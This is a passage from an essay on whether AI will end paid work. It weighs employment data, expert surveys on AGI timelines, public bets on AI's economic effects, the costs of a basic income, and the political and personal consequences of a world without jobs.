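The unemployment rate can't yet distinguish the avalanche claim from ordinary change, because it should stay low for now under either. Job moves are more useful evidence. Chace expects them to become more frequent, but since 2022 both hiring and departures have fallen across all age groups and levels of exposure to AI. This counts against his account of the years before the collapse, though not decisively, since he could reply that those years have barely begun. Pay is also useful evidence, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages fall well before the last tasks are automated. American hourly earnings rose by 3.1% in the year to October 2026,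 before adjusting for inflation, and base pay in exposed occupations has not collapsed.

The avalanche would start with agents that work reliably without supervision, so the laboratories' figures are more direct evidence about it than the employment figures are. OpenAI's agents still needed help with most of their longer tasks, and the agents in the independent test could not produce acceptable research. But Claude's share of Anthropic's work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, if the index is right. The latest detailed payroll data end in June 2026, before most of that rise. Employment figures would look much as they do now if other firms were a year or two behind the laboratories.

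## Evidence from surveys, forecasts and bets

Employment data can't yet show which of these futures is coming, so writers on both singularities often turn to what experts expect. But the dates experts give shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. Experts have also, in the past, predicted human-level AI too early and gains in AI test scores too late.

### Every task or every occupation

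The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. It asks some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what will be technically possible, not what employers will adopt.

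Korzekwa and colleagues reported the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table shows the date by which researchers thought there was a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
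|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two dates should be close together. A job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job. AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap between the dates is so large, according to Portfolio.

Respondents probably picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation". AI researchers work with tasks every day, as tests that a system passes or fails, while "occupation" suggests something like a surgeon dealing with a frightened patient. The order of the questions may widen the gap, because respondents estimate dates for a few particular jobs and name one they expect to be among the last automated before they give a date for all occupations.

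The task question nearly repeats Chace's 2026 definition of the economic singularity. People who expect it around 2040 can therefore cite the survey, and so can people who think hardly anyone working today will live to see it. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski found that writers report the task date far more often. He combined the answers to both questions into a single estimate, which makes it harder to pick whichever answer is convenient. But an average of two inconsistent answers doesn't show what researchers would believe if they noticed the inconsistency.

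AI Impacts also varies how it asks about probability. It asks some people for the year by which a milestone will have, say, a 50% chance of being feasible, and others for the probability that it will be feasible by a given year. The two questions should produce the same forecast, but people's answers tend to imply later dates when they are given the years and asked for probabilities.

The task date has moved closer in every survey. In 2016 it was 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024, eight years later, it was only 18 years away. Forecasters who weighed the evidence well would sometimes move their dates later, so these researchers probably underestimated progress in 2016, unless they have overreacted to recent products.

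The latest survey also has a narrow sample. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about a tenth of the recipients replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Another bias might shift the results in the opposite direction, since people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out.

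### Different definitions of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

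The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Quoting 2050 without that condition makes AGI sound more likely than the panel thinks it is, because an 80% chance of AGI, with even odds that it arrives by 2050 if it does arrive, gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050.

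These dates are later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though the milestone is easier. The institute's AGI doesn't need to do physical work and may cost five times as much as a person, so it could exist without causing Chace's economic singularity. The two surveys questioned different people, and the institute's panel answered more than a year later, when AI was much better, but neither difference makes it sensible to expect the harder milestone first.

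Some researchers using a looser definition of AGI think it is already here. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, but 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental discovery. The sample is small, but chance alone can't explain the difference from a median of 2050.

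Experts were giving similar dates before the current boom. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050. The survey defined this as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much weaker standard than doing every task as well. The respondents expected superintelligence less than thirty years later, which would leave time to adjust between the two singularities.

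Fewer surveys directly cover an intelligence explosion. The closest measure is growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that this growth rate would triple by 2029. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two events differ, since such a system might improve AI no faster than people do. Clark also knows more than most forecasters about the work inside a leading laboratory, and has more reason to believe in its success.

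Summaries can also misstate the question that experts answered. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had actually asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched actual progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would have given the same answer. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

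### What economists expect if AI succeeds

Many forecasts mix up what AI will be able to do with what will happen to the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two questions. They described three levels of AI ability in 2030 and asked respondents how likely each was and what the American economy would look like under each. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The respondents included 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI or AI policy and 38 superforecasters.

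The last column of the table shows labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in 2025. The forecasts for the three scenarios come from HCAMag (2026), a magazine for personnel managers.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Economists' average probability | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day | 39% | 59.2% |
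| Moderate | Almost all of those that take five days; robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14% | 55.0% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050, compared with 2.5% without assuming any scenario. The difference would make the economy 25% larger by 2050, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. But growth at that rate would not be a singularity. The United States last sustained it over a whole decade between 1992 and 2001.

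Chace's 2026 discussion paper cites this study as forecasting a permanent decline in participation by 2050, "but only by 13%". That figure is roughly right for the rapid scenario, in which participation falls from 62.6% to 55%, a drop of 7.6 percentage points, or about 12% of the labour force. But economists gave that scenario only a 14% chance. With no scenario specified, they expected participation of about 58%, a drop of roughly 7%. They attributed only about half of the drop in the rapid scenario to AI, or about 10 million jobs.

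The economists attribute half of the drop they expect in participation to causes other than AI, such as an ageing population. That is hard to reconcile with the Congressional Budget Office's projection of 62.2% participation in 2050, which is hardly any change. Either the economists are much more pessimistic than the budget office about everything except AI, or they are attributing too little of the drop to AI.

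Unemployment in the rapid scenario reaches 6%, according to Wladawsky-Berger. If that figure and the one for participation are both right, the share of adults with jobs would fall from about 60% to about 52% twenty years after machines have overtaken people at most tasks. That would be a serious loss of work, but far smaller than the one Chace predicts.

The economists mostly gave practical reasons for expecting so little change. Electricity and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity, power plants and robot factories take years to build, and some kinds of work will still need people. Narayanan makes similar arguments. The scenario also does not meet Chace's definition, because it covers only "most" tasks. Some are left for people, and in Korinek and Suh's model those tasks can be very well paid.

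Still, the economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their 80% range was 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050 and 1% to 7% for growth. The study found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, not because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. Better measurements of AI's abilities would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement.

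The forecasts for wealth distribution are closer to Chace's fears. The richest tenth of American households owned 71.2% of the wealth in 2025. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects their share to reach 80% by 2050, a level last seen in 1939. So most economists reject the prediction that jobs will disappear, but they consider greater inequality quite likely if AI advances rapidly.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

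In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. There was little difference between the predictions of experts and amateurs, or between predictions that had already failed and those still open.

AI Impacts' latest task date was 18 years ahead when researchers gave it, so it falls within the same suspicious window. But a habit of always predicting AI in about twenty years cannot explain why the distance has shrunk since 2016, when the researchers surveyed put human-level AI 45 years ahead.

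Kurzweil is easier to grade because he made many specific predictions. In 1999 he published long lists for 2009 and 2019. He later graded 147 of the 2009 predictions himself and considered 86% correct. Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the same list, and they rated its predictions true or mostly true only about 40% of the time. For the 2019 list, about a quarter of the ratings were true or mostly true, and more than half were plainly false.

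Kurzweil's poor score is a reason to put little trust in his dates, including 2045. He may still have judged the direction of progress correctly, because a prediction such as telephones that translate between languages counts as false even if the technology arrives only a few years late. The difference between 86% and 40% also shows why forecasters shouldn't grade themselves.

### Recent forecasts

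In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In February 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the 33 months between publication and the end of 2027 would stretch to about 50, moving the scenario's ending to mid-2029.

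The group has since become more confident in the original date. Its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The group's members are well-informed, so such large changes in their dates within a year suggest that nobody can predict the timing precisely.

Three of the group's staff also took part in a forecasting survey about AI progress in 2025, finishing 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did well partly because they expected faster progress than most on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. But their worst results came from overestimating progress on tests of programming and AI research. Only these three agreed to have their names published, so their ranks may overstate how well the group did.

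Most other forecasters have recently erred in the opposite direction. When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel began its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

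The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. That is close to the average pace since 2019 but much slower than the pace since 2024. The median expert also didn't expect an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks until 2030. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, as more recent estimates suggest, it would go from three hours to eight in under six months.

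Extending a trend has not worked much better. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fitted a trend to the time horizons of leading models released before AI coding agents became common. All eight later models had longer time horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. If the newer, faster trend holds, agents will complete half of all week-long test tasks by about December 2026. The choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result, according to the paper.

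Forecasters have therefore tended to predict human-level AI too early while underestimating how quickly test scores would rise. Both errors are possible because AI can get much better at tests without being able to do a whole job. An expert whose forecast of AI's time horizon was half the actual figure may still have been right about employment. Recent surprises are a good reason to expect gains in software ability earlier, but a weaker reason to bring forward forecasts of the end of paid work by as much.

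### Hanson's bet with Chace

A bet has two advantages over a survey: the loser gives something up, and both sides should agree in advance on what would settle it. Hanson and Chace had something at stake in their bet, but they did not agree on what would settle it.

In his 2016 book, Chace quoted Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that machines would show common sense within a decade. Hanson replied by offering 50-to-1 odds against "full human level common sense AI" in that time. Under the terms Chace published, Hanson would pay Chace $5,000 if machines had common sense by 23 July 2026, and Chace would pay Hanson $100 if they did not.

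Chace would break even at a probability of 100/5,100, or just under 2%, so accepting the bet showed only that he thought the chance was higher than that. The offer is stronger evidence of Hanson's view, because he would expect to lose money unless he was at least 98% sure of winning.

They didn't define common sense. Chace wrote that "you know it when you see it", and they appointed David Wood, chair of the London Futurists group, to judge. Wood does not appear to have published a verdict.

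The evidence supports either side of the bet, depending on what common sense means. Chace described it as a mental model of the world that lets its owner predict what will happen. In an example he took from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, someone throws a chair from a stage into an audience. A machine without common sense would have little idea that people would put up their hands to protect themselves, or that some would be hurt. Today's chatbots answer such questions easily, which gives Chace a good case for his $5,000. But Chace himself wrote in his mid-2026 discussion paper that AI still lacks common sense, and by that judgment he owes Hanson $100.

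### deBoer's offer to Alexander

The American writer Freddie deBoer avoided this problem by choosing official statistics. In February 2026 he offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander, one of the authors of *AI 2027*, $5,000 that the economy would stay basically "normal" until February 2029. precariatmusings (2026), in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, lists some of his conditions:

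- Unemployment is no higher than 18%.
- Employment in professional and business services has not fallen by more than 35%.
- Median household income has not fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean.

Alexander did not accept the bet, but offered to make the same one for 2036. He said he expected AGI in the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years. The newsletter describes this counter-offer as accepting on condition of a later date. deBoer does not appear to have accepted it.

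Alexander's refusal is consistent with his published views. His *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. It also gives only a 25% chance that AI would be doing even half of those jobs within three years of being able to. If the two are independent, the chance of both AGI by 2027 and adoption that fast is about 6%. His median date for AGI plus his median delay of ten years gives 2044, so even 2036 looks early on his figures. He may expect severe disruption to start well before AI does half of all knowledge work.

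deBoer's conditions are precise, but they describe a catastrophe. American unemployment has not reached 18% since the 1930s. AI could put millions of people out of work, or transform medicine and science, without his losing the bet. Someone who believed in both singularities but expected them after 2029 could happily take his side.

### A bet on explosive growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the most carefully designed of these bets. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that American real GDP per person would soon rise sharply. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, it is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. At 2% annual growth, a 15% rise takes about seven years.

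The comparison with the earlier peak rules out a rebound from a deep recession. Only humans count as "persons", even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis supplies the figures, and an arbiter will settle any dispute about them.

MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the probability of such a jump is 20%. Economists in the *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* study would consider that far too high. Even in the rapid scenario, the top of their 80% range for 2050 was growth of 7% a year. But the 20% isn't a market price, because five people agreed on the odds and Ho staked $200,000 of the $240,000 on his side.

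The odds are also hard to read as a probability because money may be worth less, or more, after explosive growth. Let v be the value of a dollar in that world compared with a dollar in an ordinary one. For each dollar staked, MacAskill's side wins four dollars worth v each with probability p and loses one ordinary dollar otherwise. It breaks even when

4vp = 1 − p, so p = 1 / (1 + 4v)

| Value of a dollar after explosive growth (v) | Break-even probability |
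|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 71% |

If machines make nearly everything cheap and everyone shares in the wealth, an extra $40,000 matters little and v is low. MacAskill's side should then refuse these odds unless it is very confident. Moll and Ho could accept them even if they believed explosive growth was quite likely, because they would be much richer when they had to pay. If growth came with the loss of most people's wages, as Chace fears, the money could be worth more to the winners than it is now, and the same odds would imply a lower probability. The contract adjusts the payments for inflation, but not for how much richer or poorer the winners have become.

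MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other risks to humanity's survival, so for him v depends on how much good such a charity could still do after the jump. The bettors have also set no money aside and rely on one another's reputations, which works only if courts and banks still function normally and the five bettors are still able to settle the bet. A bet can't pay the winner for predicting that AI will kill everyone, so its odds carry almost no information about that outcome.

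The bet tests only for an economic singularity in Nordhaus's sense, which growth of 15% in a year would support. Output per person could grow that fast while most people still had jobs. Machines could also take over most paid work by 2033 without such growth, in which case MacAskill's side would lose the bet even though Chace's economic singularity had arrived.

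## Evidence from scenarios of a world without jobs

In his 2026 discussion paper, Chace considers how people would get an income if paid work ended and who would control the machines. Surveys and bets about when paid work might end leave out both questions. Chace explores them partly through a story set in 2033 and 2034, which he considers realistic but doesn't claim is the only possible outcome.

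### The 2033 scenario

When the story begins, nearly everyone still has a job, usually guiding AI agents. The jobs keep changing. A typical worker's job description changed once in one year, twice the next and four times the year after. Then Anthropic, Google and Mistral release agents with human common sense on the same day, and OpenAI, Baidu and others follow within days. Firms that use the agents keep only a handful of people to set strategy. Within months, machines have replaced people in most jobs at most companies in rich countries.

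In this scenario, governments have only rushed and inconsistent plans. Bans on the agents soon fail. Two governments nationalise the AI companies based in their countries, and the rest regulate them more intrusively than any capitalist economy has before. One owner fights back but has almost no support except from the people he pays. Two others hand their companies to the state. By 2034 the cost of a good standard of living is falling towards zero, and governments are working out, with many mistakes, how to share the wealth.

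The story has at least six steps, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the next.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Agents have common sense by 2033 | Developers solve a problem that Chace says is still open |
| Most jobs go within months | Firms trust the agents at once, and there are enough computers and robots |
| Bans fail | Countries can't protect human jobs, alone or together |
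| Governments control the AI companies | Owners lose in court and in politics |
| Abundance follows by 2034 | Output of physical goods, as well as software, rises within about a year |
| The wealth reaches everyone | Governments agree on taxes, on who needs what and on payments to other countries |

If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% per step it would be 53%, and at 70% it would be 12%.

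The 80% is an illustration and is probably too high for the second step. The agents in the story are software, and Chace doesn't say where builders and hospitals would get the robots needed to replace most of their staff.

The 26% is also not the chance that paid work will end. Chace's main claim could still be right if the agents arrived in 2045 or firms took fifteen years to adopt them, though either would make the story wrong.

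Details such as named companies, a date and a defeated oligarch help readers picture the future and make a story more convincing. They also make it less likely, because each is one more thing that might not happen. Chace tells a story because it can make the challenges "seem more real". That is a good way to get people to plan, but it gives them no reason to think the events are likely.

Scenarios can expose gaps in a plan. In this one, wages stop in 2033 while abundance is still developing in 2034, so people would need money before the machines had produced the wealth that is supposed to pay for it. The scenario also shows that nationalisation is available only to the few countries where the companies are based.

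### Could a country keep its jobs by banning the agents?

Chace's claim that bans would fail has some support from the blog dw2, which compares a ban on robots with the ban on child labour. Factory owners were gaining less and less from employing children, because newer machines didn't need small fingers, and the economy needed educated adults. With robots, the owners' gains are growing and the economy needs people less, so a ban would be much harder to keep.

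But foreign competition mostly affects things that people can buy from abroad. A country that insisted on human teachers, judges and nurses would pay more for their services, and its taxes might be higher, but foreign rivals could not easily take over their work. Bans limited to such jobs could last a long time and would leave more paid work than there is in Chace's story.

### The cost of a basic income

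UBI is the best-known proposal for supporting people without jobs, and politicians have begun to take it seriously. *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, once cautious about the idea, now says it deserves consideration.

Chace agrees that a world without jobs would need massive redistribution, but he thinks universal basic income (UBI) is both too uniform and too low. He argued in 2025 that a single mother with a disabled child needs more than a young person starting out, and that an economy run by machines should provide much more than subsistence. In *What's wrong with UBI*, he also objected to wasting money on people like Bill Gates. He proposed a "Progressive Comfortable Income" instead, which would go only to those who need it and would be enough for a good life. He left open how to pay for it.

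The objection about Gates is weak, because taxes can take the money back. If someone earns $1 million a year, raising their tax rate by 1.2 percentage points recovers a payment of $12,000. The objection about different needs is stronger. Governments could add payments for disability, children and rent, but the British economist John Kay (2017) argues in *The basics of basic income* that after enough such adjustments the system looks very much like the one most countries already have.

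Kay's main argument is a dilemma: a basic income is either too low to live on or too expensive to provide. He uses a rule that he takes from the economist James Tobin:

t = x + 25

Here x is the basic income as a percentage of GDP per person, and t is the share of GDP that the government must collect in tax. The 25 stands for all other government spending, such as health care, schools and defence. Kay calculated that a British basic income costing about as much as existing benefits would be only 18% of median full-time earnings. Raising it to 30% would increase the average tax rate from 40% to 50% of GDP.

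The same calculation can be done for the United States, which had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, according to the official estimate reported in Fox 32 Chicago's *US population growth slowest since COVID-19 pandemic* (2026). Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $4.1 trillion. That is about 13% of GDP, which was running at $32.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables*. Under Tobin's rule, the tax rate would then be about 38% of GDP. Americans now pay a little over a quarter of GDP in tax, and their government also borrows heavily.

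Even that assumes UBI replaces all other benefits, including Social Security, which pays the average retired worker about twice as much. Keeping Social Security would raise the cost, while replacing it would cut the average retiree's benefit by about half.

Kay explicitly left technological unemployment out of his argument, so his dilemma applies to economies that produce about as much as today's. Harford (2016), in *Could an income for all provide the ultimate safety net?*, is just as sceptical about introducing a basic income now, but thinks it would make perfect sense once automation produced plenty while millions of people worked for low wages. The table shows how the burden changes as output grows, if population and prices stay the same and other public spending stays at 25% of GDP. The larger payment roughly represents Chace's comfortable income.

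| Output | Cost of $12,000 each | Tax needed | Cost of $36,000 each | Tax needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 13% of GDP | 38% | 38% of GDP | 63% |
| Doubled | 6% | 31% | 19% | 44% |
| Quadrupled | 3% | 28% | 9% | 34% |

If output doubles, a fixed payment takes half as large a share of it. With output at four times its present level, even the comfortable payment would require lower taxes than the basic one does today. So Kay's dilemma disappears if machines make the economy rich enough, but in Chace's story people need the money within months. Output would take twenty years to double at 3.5% growth a year, the rate economists expect if AI advances rapidly, and about four years even at the 18% in Korinek and Suh's model.

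The tax would also have to come from different people. Most federal revenue now comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls, much of which would disappear with wages. If the owners of capital had to pay all the tax and received 40% of today's output, the $12,000 payment and other public spending would take 94% of their income. If output doubled and they received 90% of it, a tax of 35% would be enough. It would therefore be easier to support people who had lost their wages, provided that governments could tax the owners.

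### What the pandemic showed

Chace cites the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence that governments could support a whole population. They closed much of the economy, paid people who could not work, and kept them from starving. He calls this the largest experiment ever with something like UBI. He thinks the experience also supports Kay's view, because it cost trillions of dollars and governments could not have kept it up for much longer.

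The comparison is better evidence of how quickly governments can start payments than of what a UBI would cost. Governments set up enormous payments within weeks, but many of the schemes paid part of a worker's previous wage through an employer, and few employers would remain to do that after full automation. The three American payments that went to most households totaled $3,200 per adult, about a quarter of a $12,000 annual UBI.

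The pandemic was also expensive because people stopped working and nothing replaced them, so governments handed out money while the economy produced less. If machines took over the work, output would stay the same or grow. The pandemic therefore makes long-term support look less affordable than it would be under automation, though it may be a fair guide to the first chaotic months.

### Taxing the machines or owning them

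In 2025, Chace preferred to leave the machines in private hands and tax their owners. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested something similar. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes him as saying that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for UBI if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

Owners can move themselves or their companies to countries with lower taxes, so governments would have to coordinate. There may also be less profit to tax than Chace's story implies. In the 2033 story, the AI companies compete fiercely and still earn a substantial part of the world's GDP. But competitors usually drive exceptional profits down, which is why Chace, in *What's wrong with UBI*, doubted his own "Generous Google" scenario, in which a few technology companies earn most of the world's income and agree to share it. If competition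 cut the AI companies' prices, customers would get much of the benefit, and a tax on AI profits would raise little. Governments would then do better to tax whatever stayed scarce, such as land.

Public ownership avoids the need to collect the tax. Chace is wary of it because wholly socialised economies have performed badly, and because a global body would have to own the machines for everyone in the world to benefit. A public wealth fund is a milder version, in which the state holds shares in companies that still compete. Sam Altman of OpenAI now favours such a fund, or giving everyone a right to a share of computing power, because he no longer thinks cash payments alone would be enough.

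If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, it would need $300,000 for every resident to give each of them $12,000 a year. For the United States, that is about $103 trillion, or more than three times GDP.

Existing pledges are tiny by comparison. According to Mint's October 2026 editorial *Safety net cue*, Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", and Elon Musk has said he intends to give every American child one share in SpaceX. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, 5% of it would equal a one-time payment of about $146 per American. Blaze Media's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, adds that the terms could change and that the fund's value would depend on the share price. Anthropic would contribute another 2% for every 50% it grew.

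Shares given directly to individuals would be harder for a later government to take away than a state payment. But people who need money will sell them. Many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply in the 1990s, and a few buyers ended up owning much of the country's industry. Mint suggests discouraging people from selling, so that they keep the dividends.

Chace calls his goal "Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism". The name is a reply to *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), in which the British writer Aaron Bastani also expects automation and cheap solar power to bring abundance. Bastani wants the state to provide free housing, transport, health care and education rather than give people cash to buy them. Chace wants markets to keep supplying goods, but far more cheaply. His model is Spotify, which has made music almost free, and he hopes for equivalents in clothing and construction,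 which he calls "Clothify" and "Constructify".

Both versions need the abundance to arrive first, but they differ on who should decide what the machines make. Chace would keep prices even if production cost almost nothing, because they signal demand to producers and discourage waste. Free services better address his own complaint about UBI, because a sick person automatically uses more health care than a healthy one. A country could also combine the two approaches, providing health care and housing as Bastani suggests and leaving clothes and entertainment to the market.

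### Countries without an AI company

Chace says the tax on machine owners should provide a generous income for everyone on the planet. Paying $12,000 a year to 8.3 billion people would cost about $100 trillion, roughly four-fifths of what the world now produces in a year. A smaller payment would buy a lot in poor countries, but even that would require transfers larger than any government has ever attempted. Rich countries give well under 1% of their national income in aid.

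Poor countries might also be hit early. *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) names Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines as countries where many people work in outsourced customer service and data processing. If foreign companies automated that work, these countries would lose export income and tax revenue just when more of their people needed support. In *The Great Workplace Transition fails without new economic systems*, Goertzel, who runs an AI company, expects the consequences to be far more severe there because safety nets are so incomplete. Mint calculates that paying ₹1,000 a month, a little over $10, to Indian adults who earn too little to pay income tax would cost more than ₹11 trillion a year.

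These countries would have some bargaining power. They could tax sales of AI services to their citizens, and some of them own minerals that the machines need. Cheap medical advice and teaching from AI would also help them. But taxing AI services would make them more expensive for the country's own firms, and a small country's threat to refuse the services would not worry a large AI company. In Chace's story, the host countries agree that their companies must share their rewards, but he lists transfers between countries among the problems he hasn't solved.

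### Voters whose work nobody needs

Workers have political power partly because other people need them. They can strike, and governments depend on taxes on their wages. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in dw2, warns of a "Turing Trap" in which machines replace people instead of helping them, and those without power may have no way to improve their position.

In Chace's story, presidents prove stronger than the owners of the AI companies. That protects people from the owners but leaves the presidents in control of both the companies that produce much of the world's output and the payments most voters live on. Chace asks whether voters could keep their power when the economy no longer needed them.

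Pensioners are a reason for hope. Most can't strike, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. But votes protect people only as long as governments respect elections. Rulers who ignore an election have always needed soldiers and police to obey them, and machines could also do that work.

Oil states have faced a milder version of this problem, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue without taxing many citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while most of the Gulf monarchies have never become democracies. This suggests that people would be safer if they secured their rights, and perhaps their share of the machines, while employers still needed their labor.

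### Would people miss their jobs?

Chace argues that people can find meaning without a job, and points to aristocrats, well-off retired people and children as examples of those who already do. He also cites a 2024 Gallup survey of 128,000 people, in which only 20% felt a meaningful connection to their work.

The survey is weaker evidence than it seems. Gallup measures engagement, partly by asking whether people know what their employer expects of them and have the equipment they need. A nurse on a badly run ward might score low and still find her work meaningful. Even a job people don't enjoy can give them company, a routine and the respect of others.

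Research on unemployment is much less encouraging than Chace's three groups are. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed the same Germans over several years and found that losing a job reduced their satisfaction with life far more than the lost income could explain, so money alone would not have made up for the loss.

People who lose their jobs today live in a society that expects them to work, whereas aristocrats, pensioners and children don't have to justify being without a job. *Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with life when they retired, although they had no job before or after. This supports Chace, since it suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to meet an expectation that might disappear along with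 the jobs.

The harm of being unemployed might not disappear quickly, even where unemployment is normal. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed, leaving most families with nobody in work. People walked more slowly, dropped out of clubs and borrowed fewer library books, although they had all day to read. They were also very poor and had grown up expecting to work, so the study can't show how people with a comfortable income would cope, or how their children would.

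Some people would lose more than others. Goertzel worries about those who spent years preparing for work they love, such as journalists, artists and scientists. *Sociologen*, in Dagens PS, reports that the sociologist Allison Pugh fears a basic income would help create a world in which work is a luxury for a technical elite and everyone else loses dignity. She thinks dignity comes partly from being seen by another person, as when a hairdresser chats with a customer. Unpaid work can provide that too, but people without jobs would have to organise it themselves.

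How fast jobs disappeared would also matter. In a sudden collapse, nearly everyone would be out of work together, and few people would blame themselves. If machines took over one occupation after another, the first people to lose their jobs might live for years among neighbours who still had theirs. A gradual loss of jobs could therefore do more harm to the self-respect of the first people affected, though it would give governments more time to prepare.

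## Whether change this fast can be forecast at all

Better data could narrow most of the disagreements about the two singularities, but no amount of data would resolve some objections. One of these applies to Chace's scenario, which describes life in 2034, after an event that supposedly makes the future impossible to foresee.

### The event-horizon paradox

When Chace introduced the two singularities in 2015, he wrote that the central idea of the technological one is "an event horizon beyond which the future becomes un-knowable". The notes for an episode of the podcast Future Around & Find Out use the same phrase for the end of paid work, which he thinks is approaching fast. Yet Chace (2025) expects that almost free goods and perhaps "a second Renaissance" will follow if people plan well, and warns of mass starvation if they don't. If nobody can know anything about what follows the end of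 paid work, he has no grounds for either prediction.

In a 1983 article, Vinge compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole and said that the world would pass far beyond our understanding. Yet ten years later he predicted that the human era would end, which is a claim about the period he had said we would not understand.

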